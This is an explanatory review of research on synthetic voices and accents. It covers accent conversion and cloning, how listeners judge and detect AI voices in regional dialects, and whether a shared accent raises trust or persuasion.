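OpenAI discourages broad instructions such as "Adapt to the user's accent" and "Sound local" because they may lead the model to switch languages, for example by answering in Hindi when somebody speaks English with a Hindi accent. But it also suggests the rule that "accent adaptation must not change the response language", so it seems to expect that some developers will want the accent to adapt. OpenAI doesn't describe gpt-realtime-2 as matching accents on its own.

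A developer could build an agent that guesses a caller's region from the first sentence and replies in a matching voice from a library. At least one vendor, Bijani, claims in its marketing to sell something similar. With such an agent, the developer or the client has chosen to match callers, even if nobody chose the accent that a particular caller hears.

A speech-to-speech model might also drift towards the caller's accent without being told to, though this is more speculative. Such models learn from recorded speech, and people in conversation tend to start sounding more alike. If the model did drift, a bank that switched on a feature meant to make its agent sympathetic might unknowingly end up with an agent that used Liverpool's rising intonation with callers from Liverpool. None of the companies documents such an effect, and staff testing the agent could easily miss it because they would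 mostly hear it respond to their own accents.

### How accent conversion works

Companies can also change the markers in a person's speech. Accent conversion software changes the pronunciation of live or recorded speech while keeping the speaker's voice quality. According to MobileSyrup's *Telus Digital using AI to mask accents of offshore workers*, the Canadian call-centre company Telus Digital reportedly uses such software from Tomato.ai, and union representatives consider the practice deceptive.

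An agent in Manila may say "payment" without the small puff of air that Americans put after the "p". Accent-conversion software first encodes her speech as numbers that represent what she said and how she said it. It then alters the features of her pronunciation, adding the puff of air and moving the vowels towards American ones. Finally, it decodes the result into sound using the description of her own voice quality, so the customer hears the same woman with a different accent. If the software changes only individual sounds, the customer may hear American vowels with Filipino intonation.

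*Controllable Accent Normalization via Discrete Diffusion* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how the middle step can work. The system represents speech as tokens, masks some of them and fills the gaps with tokens that suit the target accent. Reusing more of the speaker's original tokens preserves more of the original accent, so a user can control how strong it is. In the paper's tests, the system produced fewer word errors than any rival system, but its accent reduction was only competitive.

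Similar controls exist for fully synthetic speech. Yang and Hansen compared the activity inside a text-to-speech model when it processed accented and native speech. They used the average difference to shift the model's pronunciation towards native speech as it generated a cloned voice. The method needed no retraining, and the voice largely kept its timbre in tests with speaker-recognition software and human listeners.

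*Accent Vector* does the reverse and adds an accent. Lertpetchpun and colleagues further trained a text-to-speech model on native speech in another language, such as Spanish, and recorded how its internal settings changed. Applying part of that change when the model speaks English gives it a foreign accent, and applying more of it makes the accent stronger. The method can also blend two accents, and it uses no recordings of accented English.

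### How closely the accents match

Listeners may not recognise the accent that a voice is labelled with. Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *It's not a representation of me*, tested stock voices from two popular services, ElevenLabs and Speechify, as they stood in 2024. Each of the 250 participants heard voices labelled with their own accent, without being told so, and chose the accent from five options. The table shows the share who agreed with the company's label.

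| Company's label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

When listeners disagreed with the label, they usually thought the voice was American or British. ElevenLabs still scored higher for naturalness and clarity, so a company that checked only voice quality could miss that its voices had lost their accents. Current voices may well be better. The categories were also very broad. "African" covered Kenyan, Nigerian and Tanzanian voices at Speechify, and only Nigerian ones at ElevenLabs. A label that broad would be of little use to a bank that wanted to sound local in Lagos.

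The ranking was reversed for cloned voices. Another 250 listeners compared recordings of real speakers with their clones and rated the imitation of speech style at 78.5% for ElevenLabs and 69% for Speechify. Neither company did much worse with any one accent. The ratings probably reflect more than accent, since listeners could hardly ignore whether the two clips sounded like the same person.

Michel and colleagues also cloned 26 people's voices and interviewed them about the results. Eight said Speechify had neutralised their accent, and five said it had given them the wrong one. Six felt ElevenLabs had overdone their accent or put it "through a filter". Participants disagreed about whether a weaker accent was a loss, and a few liked the polished Speechify version and would have used it for presentations. One Indian participant, speaking of voice assistants in general, said the only Indian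 accent available sometimes felt like mockery.

In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 speakers with heavy regional accents. They cloned each voice with three commercial systems, from about 20 seconds of speech. Sixty-seven native speakers rated how much each clone resembled the original speaker and how easy the original and the clone were to understand.

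Listeners thought clones of accented speakers resembled the originals less than clones of standard Mandarin speakers did. The gap was clear for two of the systems, AnyVoice and MiniMax, but too small to be reliable for ElevenLabs, whose clones scored lower for resemblance overall. Clones were also easier to understand than the originals, and the improvement was larger for accented speakers. Both results would make sense if cloning had made the accented voices sound more like standard Mandarin.

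That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because listeners never rated how strong the accents were. The two sets of recordings also came from different collections, one of conversational speech and the other made for speech synthesis, so the original speakers may have differed in clarity as well as accent. Yang and colleagues also excluded listeners from the accented speakers' dialect region so that familiarity wouldn't affect the ratings. This was sensible for measuring clarity, but those listeners were the best placed to notice whether a local accent remained.

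In the same study, five speaker-recognition models showed no extra difference between accented speakers and their clones once the researchers allowed for how much each speaker's original recordings varied, but human listeners did hear a difference. Software that confirms a clone has the right voice therefore can't be trusted to confirm that it has the right accent.

IBM's attempt to build an African American-sounding voice also raises the question of who should recognise the marker. Pinhanez and colleagues wanted an educated, professional voice that spoke standard English but kept African American intonation and pronunciation. Seventeen African American staff at an IT company helped choose an actress from the auditions and warned against slang and stereotypes. A model trained only on her 5.5 hours of recordings had faults in articulation and prosody, so the team added 60 hours of speech from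 four other speakers, none of them African American.

They then played the voice to American crowd workers. Of 713 judgements, 27% identified the speaker as Black and 62% as white. For a comparable voice made from a white woman's recordings, the figures were 2% and 85%. When other workers matched the first voice to faces, they chose Black women 36% of the time and white women 58%.

Individual clips varied in ways the averages don't show. For one clip, 15% of responses to the direct question identified the speaker as Black, compared with 94% in the matching task. For another, the share fell from 84% to 29%. The faces offered in the matching task, or chance, must account for some of this. IBM also had to exclude about two-thirds of the workers, most of them because it suspected they were bots.

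Ten African American IT workers later heard the voice, and all agreed it sounded Black. But they came from the pool that had helped choose the actress, and they knew what the voice was meant to be. After hearing her real recordings, one said the developers "took a little bit of her Black away". The group suggested that the crowd workers had expected slang and bad grammar from a Black speaker and so failed to recognise one who used neither. Pinhanez and colleagues find this persuasive, though the 60 hours of other people's speech may also have diluted the accent.

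The team concluded that no ethical version of the voice was likely to satisfy both audiences for now, because most Americans would recognise it as Black only if it conformed to stereotypes that African Americans reject. Their studies don't establish this, because the crowd workers never heard the actress's own recordings. If they had heard them and recognised her as Black, the problem would have been in the software.

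## What listeners infer about the speaker behind a synthetic voice

When the bank's agent greets the woman in Barnsley, she may infer what kind of person is speaking, perhaps someone local, friendly and down to earth. She may also assume that the speaker is human. People can make either judgement without the other. Someone who knows that Siri is software may still think it sounds posh, and someone who can't place a voice may be sure that it is human.

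### How to isolate one feature of speech

The matched-guise experiment dates from 1960, when Wallace Lambert and colleagues had bilingual speakers read the same passage in French and English. They let listeners believe each recording came from a different person and asked them to rate each reader's character. The method is named for the two readings, which were "guises" of one speaker.

A speaker who switches accents may also become livelier or slower, so listeners may not be reacting to the accent alone. Researchers who study a single sound can avoid this problem by cutting the sound out of one recording and pasting it into another. Synthetic speech makes this easier, because software can generate a sentence twice in the same voice with only that sound changed.

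Keaton used both techniques to study the endings "-ing" and "-in'", as in "talking" and "talkin'". English speakers in many places use both endings. Earlier studies of human speech found that Americans tend to think people who often say "-in'" are less intelligent and less professional, though sometimes friendlier. Keaton wanted to know whether listeners would judge a computer voice the same way.

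In her first experiment, 191 students at the University of California, Davis, heard a one-minute news report read by two American women and two Amazon synthetic voices from 2022. The report had ten verbs that could end either way, and the four readings each student heard used "-ing" for all ten, seven, three or none of them. Different students heard the same voice with different endings, so Keaton could separate the effect of the ending from that of the voice. The students thought they were helping to choose a voice for a news app, and they rated each voice on sliders from 0 to 100 for qualities such as intelligence, professionalism and trustworthiness.

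Voices that used "-in'" more often were rated less intelligent and less professional, two ratings that Keaton combined into a measure of social status. This happened with both human and computer voices, but the human voices gained more from using only "-ing" and lost more from using only "-in'". When students judged whether a voice suited the news, the endings mattered about equally for both. The endings had no clear effect on trustworthiness or on how human a voice seemed, so a marker can evidently change how educated a machine sounds without changing how far people trust it.

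### Mistaking a computer for a person

All four voices in Keaton's other two experiments were synthetic ones that Google had released by 2023. The listeners were 168 students in the first experiment and 247 Californians aged 40 and over in the second. Some heard the voices read a news item, and others heard them introduce music as a radio DJ. After rating all four voices, the listeners heard a short clip of each again and said whether it was a human or a computer. The students answered "computer" 69% of the time and "human" 27% of the time. The older group answered "computer" 60% of the time and "human" 32%.

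Students gave much lower ratings to voices they thought were computers. Their median ratings were about 10 points lower for credibility, which combined trustworthiness with suitability for broadcasting, and about 25 points lower for humanlikeness. Older listeners also gave lower ratings to voices they thought were computers on all six measures Keaton used for them, including trustworthiness and friendliness.

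These gaps don't prove that believing a voice is human makes people trust it. Keaton didn't assign the beliefs, and she asked about them after listeners had rated the voices. Listeners may have decided a voice was human because they enjoyed it, or a smoother voice may have led to both the better rating and the "human" answer. A stronger test would be to play everyone the same voice and tell only half that it was a computer.

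The later experiments also complicate the idea that markers mean less in a computer's voice. Among the students, the effect of "-in'" on status depended on the programme, not on whether they thought the voice was a computer. A newsreader who used only "-ing" had the highest status, while a DJ who did so had the lowest. Among older listeners, a voice that used only "-in'" lost more status and trust if they believed it was a computer. So the weaker effect in the first experiment may not hold for other listeners, or for voices that are harder to identify as synthetic. It is safer to conclude that listeners apply the human meanings of "-in'" to computers, and that the strength of the effect varies with the audience and the setting.

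### Stereotypes about voices that people know are artificial

In *AI-ccent judgements*, Liu, Bradshaw and Chodroff (2026) told all their listeners that the voices were AI-generated. Twenty British and 20 American adults rated 16 ElevenLabs voices from 1 to 6. Each of four accents (Yorkshire, standard southern British, General American and Southern American) had two male and two female voices. Listeners rated the Yorkshire voices the most trustworthy and the standard southern British voices the most professional.

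This resembles a pattern in studies of human accents, where people often find speakers with standard accents more competent and some regional speakers more likeable or honest. It is also the nearest thing so far to evidence about the bank's agent. The woman in Barnsley might still find its accent trustworthy even if she knew she was talking to software.

However, it is hard to attribute the result to a shared background, because half the listeners were American and Yorkshire voices still came top across the two groups combined. The Americans may have picked up a good opinion of the accent from television, or simply liked the sound of it. An accent's reputation can earn trust from people who don't share the accent, and a company could exploit this by using one Yorkshire voice for everybody, without matching it to each caller.

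The study is also small, and it isn't strictly a matched-guise experiment, because each accent came in four voices that differed from the other accents' voices in more than pronunciation. A couple of particularly warm Yorkshire voices from ElevenLabs could have produced much of the difference.

The same problem affects Holliday (2023), *Siri, you've changed!*, although that study had far more listeners. In April 2021, Apple was testing a choice of four American voices for Siri, and some users said the two new ones sounded Black. Holliday had 485 Americans listen to all four voices reading the same passage and describe the speaker. Of the two older voices, 3% of listeners thought Voice 1 was Black and 1% thought Voice 4 was. For the new Voices 2 and 3, the figures were 37% and 42%.

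Listeners rated all four voices fairly highly, but found Voice 3 less competent, less professional and funnier than the others. They were also more likely to guess that the speaker was from the Southeast and that the speaker was under 26. Holliday argues that listeners pictured a stock character from American media, a funny but underachieving young Black man, and judged the software accordingly.

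That fits the research she cites on human voices, in which Americans often rate Black speakers lower on competence and higher on sociability. But Voice 2 sounded Black to nearly as many people and didn't get the same low ratings. Holliday suggests that its female sound may have softened the stereotype. Something else about Voice 3, such as its apparent youth, may instead have lowered its ratings. Four voices are too few to separate these explanations.

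Holliday then measured 34 acoustic features of the voices to see which correlated with listeners hearing a voice as Black. Lower pitch and a measure linked to breathiness stood out. The two female-sounding voices averaged 155 Hz (Voice 2) and 210 Hz (Voice 4), while the two male-sounding voices had about the same pitch. When two voices differ in dozens of ways, almost any of the differences could correlate with what listeners think of them. A later experiment could test the effect of pitch by generating Voice 4 at 155 Hz and checking whether more people hear it as Black.

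### Whether anyone is there

People are poor at recognising good synthetic speech. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners judged whether voices were AI-generated. They were right only about 60% of the time, while guessing would give about 50%.

Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, had 47 Americans listen to real, fully synthetic and partly synthetic recordings and mark any part that sounded artificial. Listeners marked only 8% of the speech in the fully synthetic recordings, compared with 4% in the real ones. But they rated the synthetic recordings lower for quality, so they seem to have heard some difference without concluding that the voice was fake.

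These people left nearly everything unmarked, so the 96% alone does not show that they were good at recognising real speech. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates sensitivity, which is how well a listener can tell human clips from AI clips, from bias, which is how readily the listener gives one answer whatever the clip. A percentage of correct answers mixes the two together.

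The theory assumes that each clip gives the listener an impression of humanness, which varies from clip to clip. Human clips give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets overlap. The listener answers "human" whenever the impression passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is how far the threshold lies from the midpoint between them. If H is the share of human clips that the listener calls "human" and F is the share of AI clips that the listener calls "human", then:

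d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the listener can't tell the clips apart at all. A negative c means the listener leans towards answering "human".

In a hypothetical example, a listener hears 100 human and 100 AI clips in a standard variety of English, then 100 of each in a local dialect.

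| | Standard variety | Local dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Human clips called "human" | 60 | 77 |
| AI clips called "human" | 40 | 59 |
| Correct answers overall | 60% | 59% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Bias (c) | 0 | −0.48 |

For the standard variety, z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.40) is −0.253, which gives a d′ of 0.51 and a c of 0. The listener tells the clips apart equally well in the dialect, and the overall score hardly changes. But 59 AI clips pass as human in the dialect, compared with 40 in the standard variety, a difference that matters to both fraudsters and banks.

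### Dundee dialect and the answer "human"

The psychologist Neil Kirk found this kind of shift in Scotland. *Eh? Aye!* (Kirk, 2025) compared Scottish Standard English with Dundonian, the dialect of Dundee, using six phrases in both varieties, such as "The dog had five puppies" and "The doag had fev puppies". Kirk recorded male speakers and used AI software to give each a new voice. Listeners heard the natural and altered recordings and decided whether each came from a human or AI.

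The 100 listeners in his first experiment, mostly Scottish, told the clips apart better than chance. Dialect made no significant difference to their sensitivity, but it did affect their bias. They leaned towards answering "human", mainly for the Dundonian clips. Another 100 listeners, from southern and eastern England, were worse at telling the clips apart. They also leaned towards "human", but more evenly across the two varieties.

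Abertay University's press release *Study shows that AI can convincingly mimic regional dialects* reports that Scottish listeners correctly identified genuine voices 57% of the time and English listeners 52%. These percentages give an idea of how hard the task was, but they can't show the effect of dialect, for the reason explained in the invented example.

The software changed the speakers' voices, but the Dundonian pronunciation came from real people, so a listener who thought "only a person from round here would say it like that" was partly right. Text-to-speech software producing "doag" and "fev" by itself might make mistakes that a local would notice, as Australians did with the voices ElevenLabs labelled Australian in 2024. The experiments show what happens when the dialect is convincing, and fraudsters or companies could make it convincing the same way, by having a local speaker read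 the words.

### Why a dialect might sound human

Kirk's explanation is that people don't expect technology to talk as they do. In an interview with the technology news site DIGIT, he asked why you would expect it to do so "if technology has never spoken like you" or understood you. A Dundonian who has spent years repeating things in a more standard accent to a voice assistant has good reason not to expect a Dundonian voice from a machine.

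The Scottish results fit this explanation well. An expectation about machines should change how readily people answer "human" without changing how well they tell human and AI voices apart, and that is what happened. Other research also gives the premise some support. Seven of the 26 people Michel and colleagues interviewed felt that American and British accents dominate AI voices. In a later study, *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* (2026), telling listeners that AI can reproduce Scottish accents and dialects reduced their "human" answers, as it should if the expectation was causing them.

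The English results are harder to interpret. People in Kent don't hear machines speak Dundonian either, so if the explanation is that technology doesn't talk that way, they should have shown the same extra leaning towards "human" for the Dundonian clips. Perhaps both varieties just sounded Scottish to them, and equally unlike a satnav. Or perhaps listeners respond to voices that sound like their own community, in which case neither variety had a particular effect on English listeners and their leaning towards "human" was a general habit. Kirk's experiments included no English dialects, so the results fit either explanation. Playing Dundonian and, say, Norfolk speech to people from both places would help to distinguish them.

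One rival explanation is that any informal or non-standard speech sounds human, because people think of computers as formal. Keaton's results count against it. In her first experiment "-in'" didn't make voices seem more human, and in the second the students found voices that used only "-in'" less humanlike. She suggests this is because real people rarely use "-in'" every time. But her results are also a problem for a broad version of Kirk's account, since people seldom hear "-in'" from machines either. Their results may differ because "-in'" is common all over the English-speaking world, while "fev" for "five" suggests a particular place. It may also matter that her listeners rated humanlikeness on a scale, while his had to choose between two answers.

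Another possibility is that people's own accent sounds more natural to them, whatever they expect of technology. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (Huang, Sanders and Cooper, 2026), 25 listeners rated thousands of clips in ten English accents. Software had generated or reprocessed most of the clips. Listeners who shared the speaker's accent rated naturalness 3.62 on average on a five-point scale, while the rest rated it 3.49. The gap was about the same size for unprocessed human recordings alone, but too uncertain to count as a real difference.

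This doesn't seriously threaten Kirk's explanation. Nineteen of the 25 listeners were American and only one was Scottish, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the overall gap arose because most of the software was trained on American speech and so reproduced American accents best. Also, "natural" doesn't always mean "human", since their listeners found several synthetic voices more natural than the real recordings, which had some background noise. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), which drew on 320 raters, likewise found that ratings of accented synthetic speech depend on how researchers word the instructions and who does the rating.

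Kirk's account is therefore the best available explanation of the Scottish results, but it is not yet clear whether the results arise because machines don't speak Dundonian or because they don't speak like the listener.

### Two ways for a marker to earn trust

A local accent could gain the Barnsley caller's trust by making the agent seem like one of her own group, by making it seem human, or both. Liu and colleagues' listeners knew that every voice was artificial, so their trust in the Yorkshire voices can't have depended on mistaking them for people. Kirk found that a dialect made listeners more likely to think a voice was human, but he didn't measure whether they trusted it more as a result.

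The two effects can also conflict. In *Same person, different personality?* (2026), researchers recorded the same men speaking Scottish Standard English and Dundonian, with no AI involved. Listeners found the men considerably more competent and attractive in the standard variety. A bank that gave its synthetic agent a Dundee accent might therefore lead more callers to believe they were talking to a person, but also to judge that person less competent.

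A rough calculation suggests how much sounding human might add to a voice's credibility. In the invented example, the dialect caused 19 more AI clips out of 100 to pass as human. In Keaton's second experiment, voices that students believed were human scored about 10 points higher for credibility. If the belief caused that whole gap, which is doubtful, the dialect would raise average credibility by 19% of 10 points, or about 2 points out of 100. This small average would combine 19 cases in which a fooled listener gave the voice 10 extra points with 81 in which nothing changed. A fraudster who makes thousands of calls would care about the 19.

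An experiment could test whether a local accent gains trust by making the voice seem human or through the accent's associations. It would give people the same advice in their own accent and in another one, and tell half of them at the start that the voice is a machine. If the local accent's advantage disappeared among those who were told and believed it, the accent must have worked by making the voice seem human. If the advantage stayed the same, it must have come from the accent's associations. Comparing listeners from different places would then show whether those associations come from shared background or from the accent's general reputation.

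The reason people trust a regional voice also affects how long the advantage is likely to last. If they trust a Dundonian voice because they assume machines can't speak Dundonian, the effect should fade as regional voices like Google's become common. If they trust it because it sounds like home, the effect may continue long after they get used to machines that talk that way.

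## Whether a shared accent or speech style increases trust and persuasion

People sometimes trust a voice more when it has their own accent, but the effect is unreliable, and in several experiments listeners preferred a standard or prestigious accent. Much of the evidence consists only of listeners' ratings. In the experiments that measured choices or changes of opinion, the words and delivery generally had more effect than the group the voice seemed to belong to.

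### Four possible explanations

If a Yorkshire accent does help the bank's agent in Barnsley, four main explanations are possible. The best known is similarity-attraction, the tendency to like and believe people who resemble oneself. If this explanation is right, a caller from Barnsley should trust a Yorkshire voice more than a southern one, and a caller from Brighton should trust the southern voice more.

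Another possible explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in what they hear. Familiar speech takes less effort to understand, and listeners may mistake that ease for a sign that a statement is true. Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar proposed this in 2010, after Americans rated trivia, such as the claim that a giraffe can go without water longer than a camel, as less true when it was spoken in a foreign accent. On this account, the effect depends on how often someone has heard an accent, regardless of whose it is. The woman in Barnsley has heard southern English on television all her life, so a southern voice should lose little credibility with her unless the line is bad.

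Later experiments provide little support for this idea. Accent had no effect on credibility when Swiss listeners heard several accents of French, when listeners in Barcelona heard Latin American Spanish, or when Americans heard British and Southern US voices. Two teams also looked for an effect of fluency itself and didn't find one.

The accent's reputation could matter instead. If people generally think of Yorkshire speakers as honest, the accent should help the bank in Brighton as well as in Barnsley. That would fit Liu and colleagues' finding that a mixed group of British and American listeners gave Yorkshire voices high trust ratings. But an accent that suggests warmth without competence might hurt an agent who is explaining a pension, even if it suits one who is apologising for a mistake.

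Entrainment differs from the other three because it happens during the conversation. If people trust a partner whose speech moves towards theirs, trust should grow as the call goes on, and it should depend on how far the voice has moved. An agent with a fixed Yorkshire accent would gain no trust this way, even from callers with the same accent.

An experimenter can separate similarity from reputation by playing two accents to two groups of listeners. Suppose people in Barnsley rate a Yorkshire voice *a* points above a southern one, and people in Brighton rate the southern voice *b* points above the Yorkshire one. Then:

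own-accent advantage = (a + b) / 2

general advantage of the Yorkshire voice = (a − b) / 2

If only similarity matters, *a* equals *b* and the general advantage is zero. If only reputation matters, listeners in Brighton and Barnsley prefer the Yorkshire voice by the same amount, so *b* equals −*a* and the own-accent advantage is zero.

Fluency could also produce an own-accent advantage. To distinguish it from similarity, an experimenter would need people who know an accent well but don't think of it as their own, such as a Londoner who has worked in Barnsley for twenty years. If fluency is the cause, she should trust the Yorkshire voice nearly as much as the locals do. Testing entrainment would require live conversations in which the voice adapts to half the callers and stays the same for the rest.

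### Swedes, Americans and travel tips

In *Similarity is More Important than Expertise*, Dahlbäck, Wang and colleagues (2007) asked 48 American and 48 Swedish students to evaluate a website with spoken tips about New York or Stockholm, supposedly posted by young travellers. All the tips were in English, spoken with either an American or a Swedish accent. The restaurants and clubs were fictitious, so the same tips could be used for both cities with only the place names changed.

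The choice of cities tested similarity against expertise, because a Swede ought to know Stockholm better than an American does. The students recognized this, rating Swedish speakers' familiarity with Stockholm at 7.86 on a ten-point scale and American speakers' at 7.14. They rated American speakers as more familiar with New York, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Yet both nationalities gave higher ratings to voices with their own accent and to the information those voices provided.

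| Listeners and rating | American accent | Swedish accent |
|---|---|---|
| Americans, quality of the voice | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Swedes, quality of the voice | 6.08 | 6.21 |
| Americans, value of the information | 6.69 | 6.08 |
| Swedes, value of the information | 5.96 | 6.35 |

The voice score combined qualities such as honesty, reliability and competence. Americans preferred the American voices by 0.98 points, and Swedes preferred the Swedish ones by 0.13. By the formulas above, the own-accent advantage was about 0.55 and the American accent's general advantage was about 0.4. For the value of the information, the gaps were 0.61 for Americans and 0.39 for Swedes, so the own-accent advantage was 0.5 and the general advantage about 0.1. A shared accent therefore raised both ratings by roughly half a point out of ten, a moderate effect given that individual ratings typically varied by about one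 point.

This result may not carry over to the bank's agent, because the speakers were real people and the students believed that real users had submitted the tips. Dahlbäck and colleagues also point out that a Swede might reasonably expect another Swede to share her taste in restaurants. A human speaker's accent would then be fair evidence that a recommendation will suit the listener, but a synthetic voice's accent would not, because software has no taste in restaurants. Swedish-accented English may also have been easier for Swedes to follow, so fluency could again explain the result.

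Dahlbäck and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Swedes and Americans admitted to more socially undesirable behaviour when a voice interface had their own accent. Such admissions are closer to behaviour than ratings are, and a bank or an insurer might find them more useful than a higher rating.

Other people have shown no such preference for their own accent. In *Impact of English Regional Accents on User Acceptance of Voice User Interfaces*, Niculescu, White and colleagues had 64 Singaporeans rate two virtual help-desk assistants, one with a Singaporean accent and one with a British accent, for trustworthiness, politeness and other qualities. They expected the local accent to make the assistant more acceptable, but the results contradicted this. Another team asked more than 500 British people what accent a robot should have. Standard southern British English was the most popular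 answer, at 37%, and only about 4% wanted the robot to share their own accent. However, people may not know what will win their trust, and stating a preference about robots in general is very different from making a decision on the phone.

### Robots that speak dialect

In *Ick bin een Berlina*, Kühne, Herbold and colleagues (2024) tested whether a local dialect would make people trust a robot. They showed 120 German speakers a 31-second video in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, talked about a Picasso painting. Some heard it speak standard German and others heard the Berlin dialect, which German media tend to give to simple but likeable characters. The same man recorded both versions, so this was a matched-guise experiment that used a human voice.

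Average trust in the robot was 4.72 out of 7 when it spoke the standard language and 4.59 when it spoke the dialect, a difference that could easily be chance. Ratings of competence were also almost identical. But among people who saw the dialect-speaking robot, those who said they spoke the dialect well trusted it more. Each standard deviation of proficiency went with 0.27 standard deviations more trust, and proficiency accounted for about 7% of the variation in trust among them. How often they used the dialect made no reliable difference. Kühne and colleagues suggest that being able to speak a dialect is part of a person's self-image in a way that using it every day is not.

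This result is consistent with similarity-attraction, but it is fragile. The link between proficiency and trust was no longer statistically reliable after Kühne and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, time spent living in Berlin and viewing device. With the same adjustments, better dialect speakers also tended to place more trust in the robot that spoke standard German, and the association was nearly as large (0.31 standard deviations, against 0.35 for the dialect-speaking robot, with neither reliable). If people who speak the dialect well are somewhat more trusting of both robots, the robot's dialect can't be the reason. The researchers analysed the two robots separately, so they did not directly test whether the relationships differed.

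Experiments with other robots have had mixed results. *The impact of mixed-cultural speech on the stereotypical perception of a virtual robot* describes its authors' earlier work with regional varieties of German. People thought the robot was more competent when it spoke standard German, but the more dialect they spoke themselves, the better they rated the regional version. Kühne and colleagues' review reports that staff and patients in Norwegian hospitals accepted a robot more readily when it spoke the Trøndersk dialect, which Norwegians find pleasant. Native speakers of Arabic were more likely to comply with a robot's requests when it used standard Arabic. They complied with a dialect-speaking robot mainly when it also seemed knowledgeable and spoke persuasively.

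The same review describes a hotel robot whose use of a local German dialect had no effect on people's attitudes. Dialect speakers leaned slightly against it, possibly because its text-to-speech software made mistakes that only they would notice. Such mistakes are a practical problem for voice matching.

The dialect's reputation explains more of these results than its similarity to the listener's own speech, since several of the results depend on what people in the region think of the dialect. Similarity may still contribute a little among listeners who speak the dialect well, but evidently not enough to give a dialect-speaking robot a reliable advantage.

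### British voices for American listeners

In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported a direct test with synthetic voices. They told 199 American students they would hear search results from a new smart speaker application. Eight Amazon voices, half with American accents and half with British ones, each read a statement on a topic such as the health risks of e-cigarettes. Half the statements each student heard were accurate, and the rest contained errors. The students rated the information and the voice from 1 to 100.

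On average, the students rated accurate statements 12 points higher for accuracy than faulty ones when the voice was American, but only 8 points higher when it was British. Students who rarely or never used voice assistants also rated the British voices' statements about 4 points more accurate and more believable overall. Regular users showed no such preference.

Similarity predicts the opposite result, because the American voices shared the listeners' accent. Fluency does too, since Americans should find American speech easiest to process. The obvious explanation is that British English has a reputation for sounding cultured, but that doesn't explain why regular users showed no effect, unless they have learned to treat an assistant's accent as a software setting.

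If the result holds, a British accent would make people worse at telling good information from bad, which is more worrying than a simple preference. But the gap between accurate and faulty statements could have narrowed because the faulty ones sounded better, the accurate ones sounded worse, or both. The researchers also tested many possible effects on eight ratings, and the accent results only just passed the usual statistical threshold. Accent made no difference to how trustworthy the students found the voices themselves. A replication with more than eight topics would test whether the effect is real.

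### When people rely less on their own variety

In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) measured people's behaviour as well as their opinions, though they tested text agents rather than voices. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 people who used queer slang. Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about easily missed details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. The agent suggested answers in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own variety for the other.

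Participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. They believed they would earn points for accepting correct suggestions and rejecting wrong ones. Reliance was the share of suggestions they accepted. Basoah and colleagues predicted that people would rely more on an agent that wrote the way they did.

Speakers of African American English relied slightly more on the standard agent, by 0.12 standard deviations. They also trusted it more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and clearly preferred it when asked to choose. Queer slang users also relied more on the standard agent, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The paper's abstract nevertheless reports greater reliance on standard English for both groups. Queer slang users trusted the two agents about equally. They had a stronger sense that somebody was there with the slang agent, but also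 found it more frustrating.

Their comments help to explain this. Some participants enjoyed the slang ("I enjoy being called diva!") or felt that the agent talked like them. Others thought it was mocking them. One said that African American English from the agent "sounds like a joke and not natural", and another objected to a machine using the dialect unless a Black person had programmed it. Several thought standard English sounded more professional, or more like how an AI should talk.

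People who share a speech style usually share some history, and these participants knew that the agent had none. They may also have shared other Americans' stereotypes about competence. Both possibilities are reasons to doubt that people automatically trust a voice that matches their own.

But the result may not apply to speech. A text agent can signal a group only through its words and spelling, so every marker looks deliberate. GPT-4 also wrote the phrases, imitating celebrities such as RuPaul for the queer slang, and some participants complained that nobody talks like that all the time. An accent can be much subtler. IBM's African American-sounding voice, for example, spoke standard English. Listeners might accept such an accent from a machine even if they dislike slang, or might not notice it enough to object.

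### Voices that change during the conversation

Research on entrainment with machines has often studied how people adapt to the machine. Cowan (2019), in *The impact of accented synthetic speech on lexical choice in human-machine dialogue*, found that a synthetic voice's accent influenced whether people used American words or their alternatives. Speakers seem to choose words they expect their partner to understand, which is sensible when talking to a foreigner and need not involve any trust.

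People also shift their speech more toward accents they regard favourably. Speaking alike may therefore be a result of liking someone as well as a cause of it, and a correlation between the two can't show which came first.

Craig, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Can you repeat that again?*, asked how people judge voice assistants that accommodate the user's speech too much or too little. Too much accommodation may sound like mimicry, for example when a voice suddenly picks up the caller's accent. But the participants only imagined a first conversation, so the study did not test whether trust grows as a real system shifts towards the user's speech turn by turn, as the entrainment explanation requires.

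### Three kinds of vocal cue

Discussions of "familiar" or "similar" voices often conflate three things. The first is a group marker, such as a Yorkshire accent. The second is individual likeness, where a voice resembles the listener's own, for instance in timbre. The third is a way of speaking that sounds honest or confident to nearly everyone, whatever the speaker's group.

A company would use accent, timbre and confident delivery differently because each would reach different listeners. A Yorkshire accent might appeal to two neighbours in Barnsley for the same reason, but a voice that matched one neighbour's timbre would resemble only hers. A confident delivery should work on both of them and on people outside Yorkshire.

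The best evidence on individual likeness comes from *A Threat or a Promise?*, the doctoral dissertation of the marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun (2023). Hyun measured timbre with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, which are sets of numbers that summarise how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies, adjusted to reflect human hearing. Software calculates them for two voices, and the closer the numbers, the more alike the voices.

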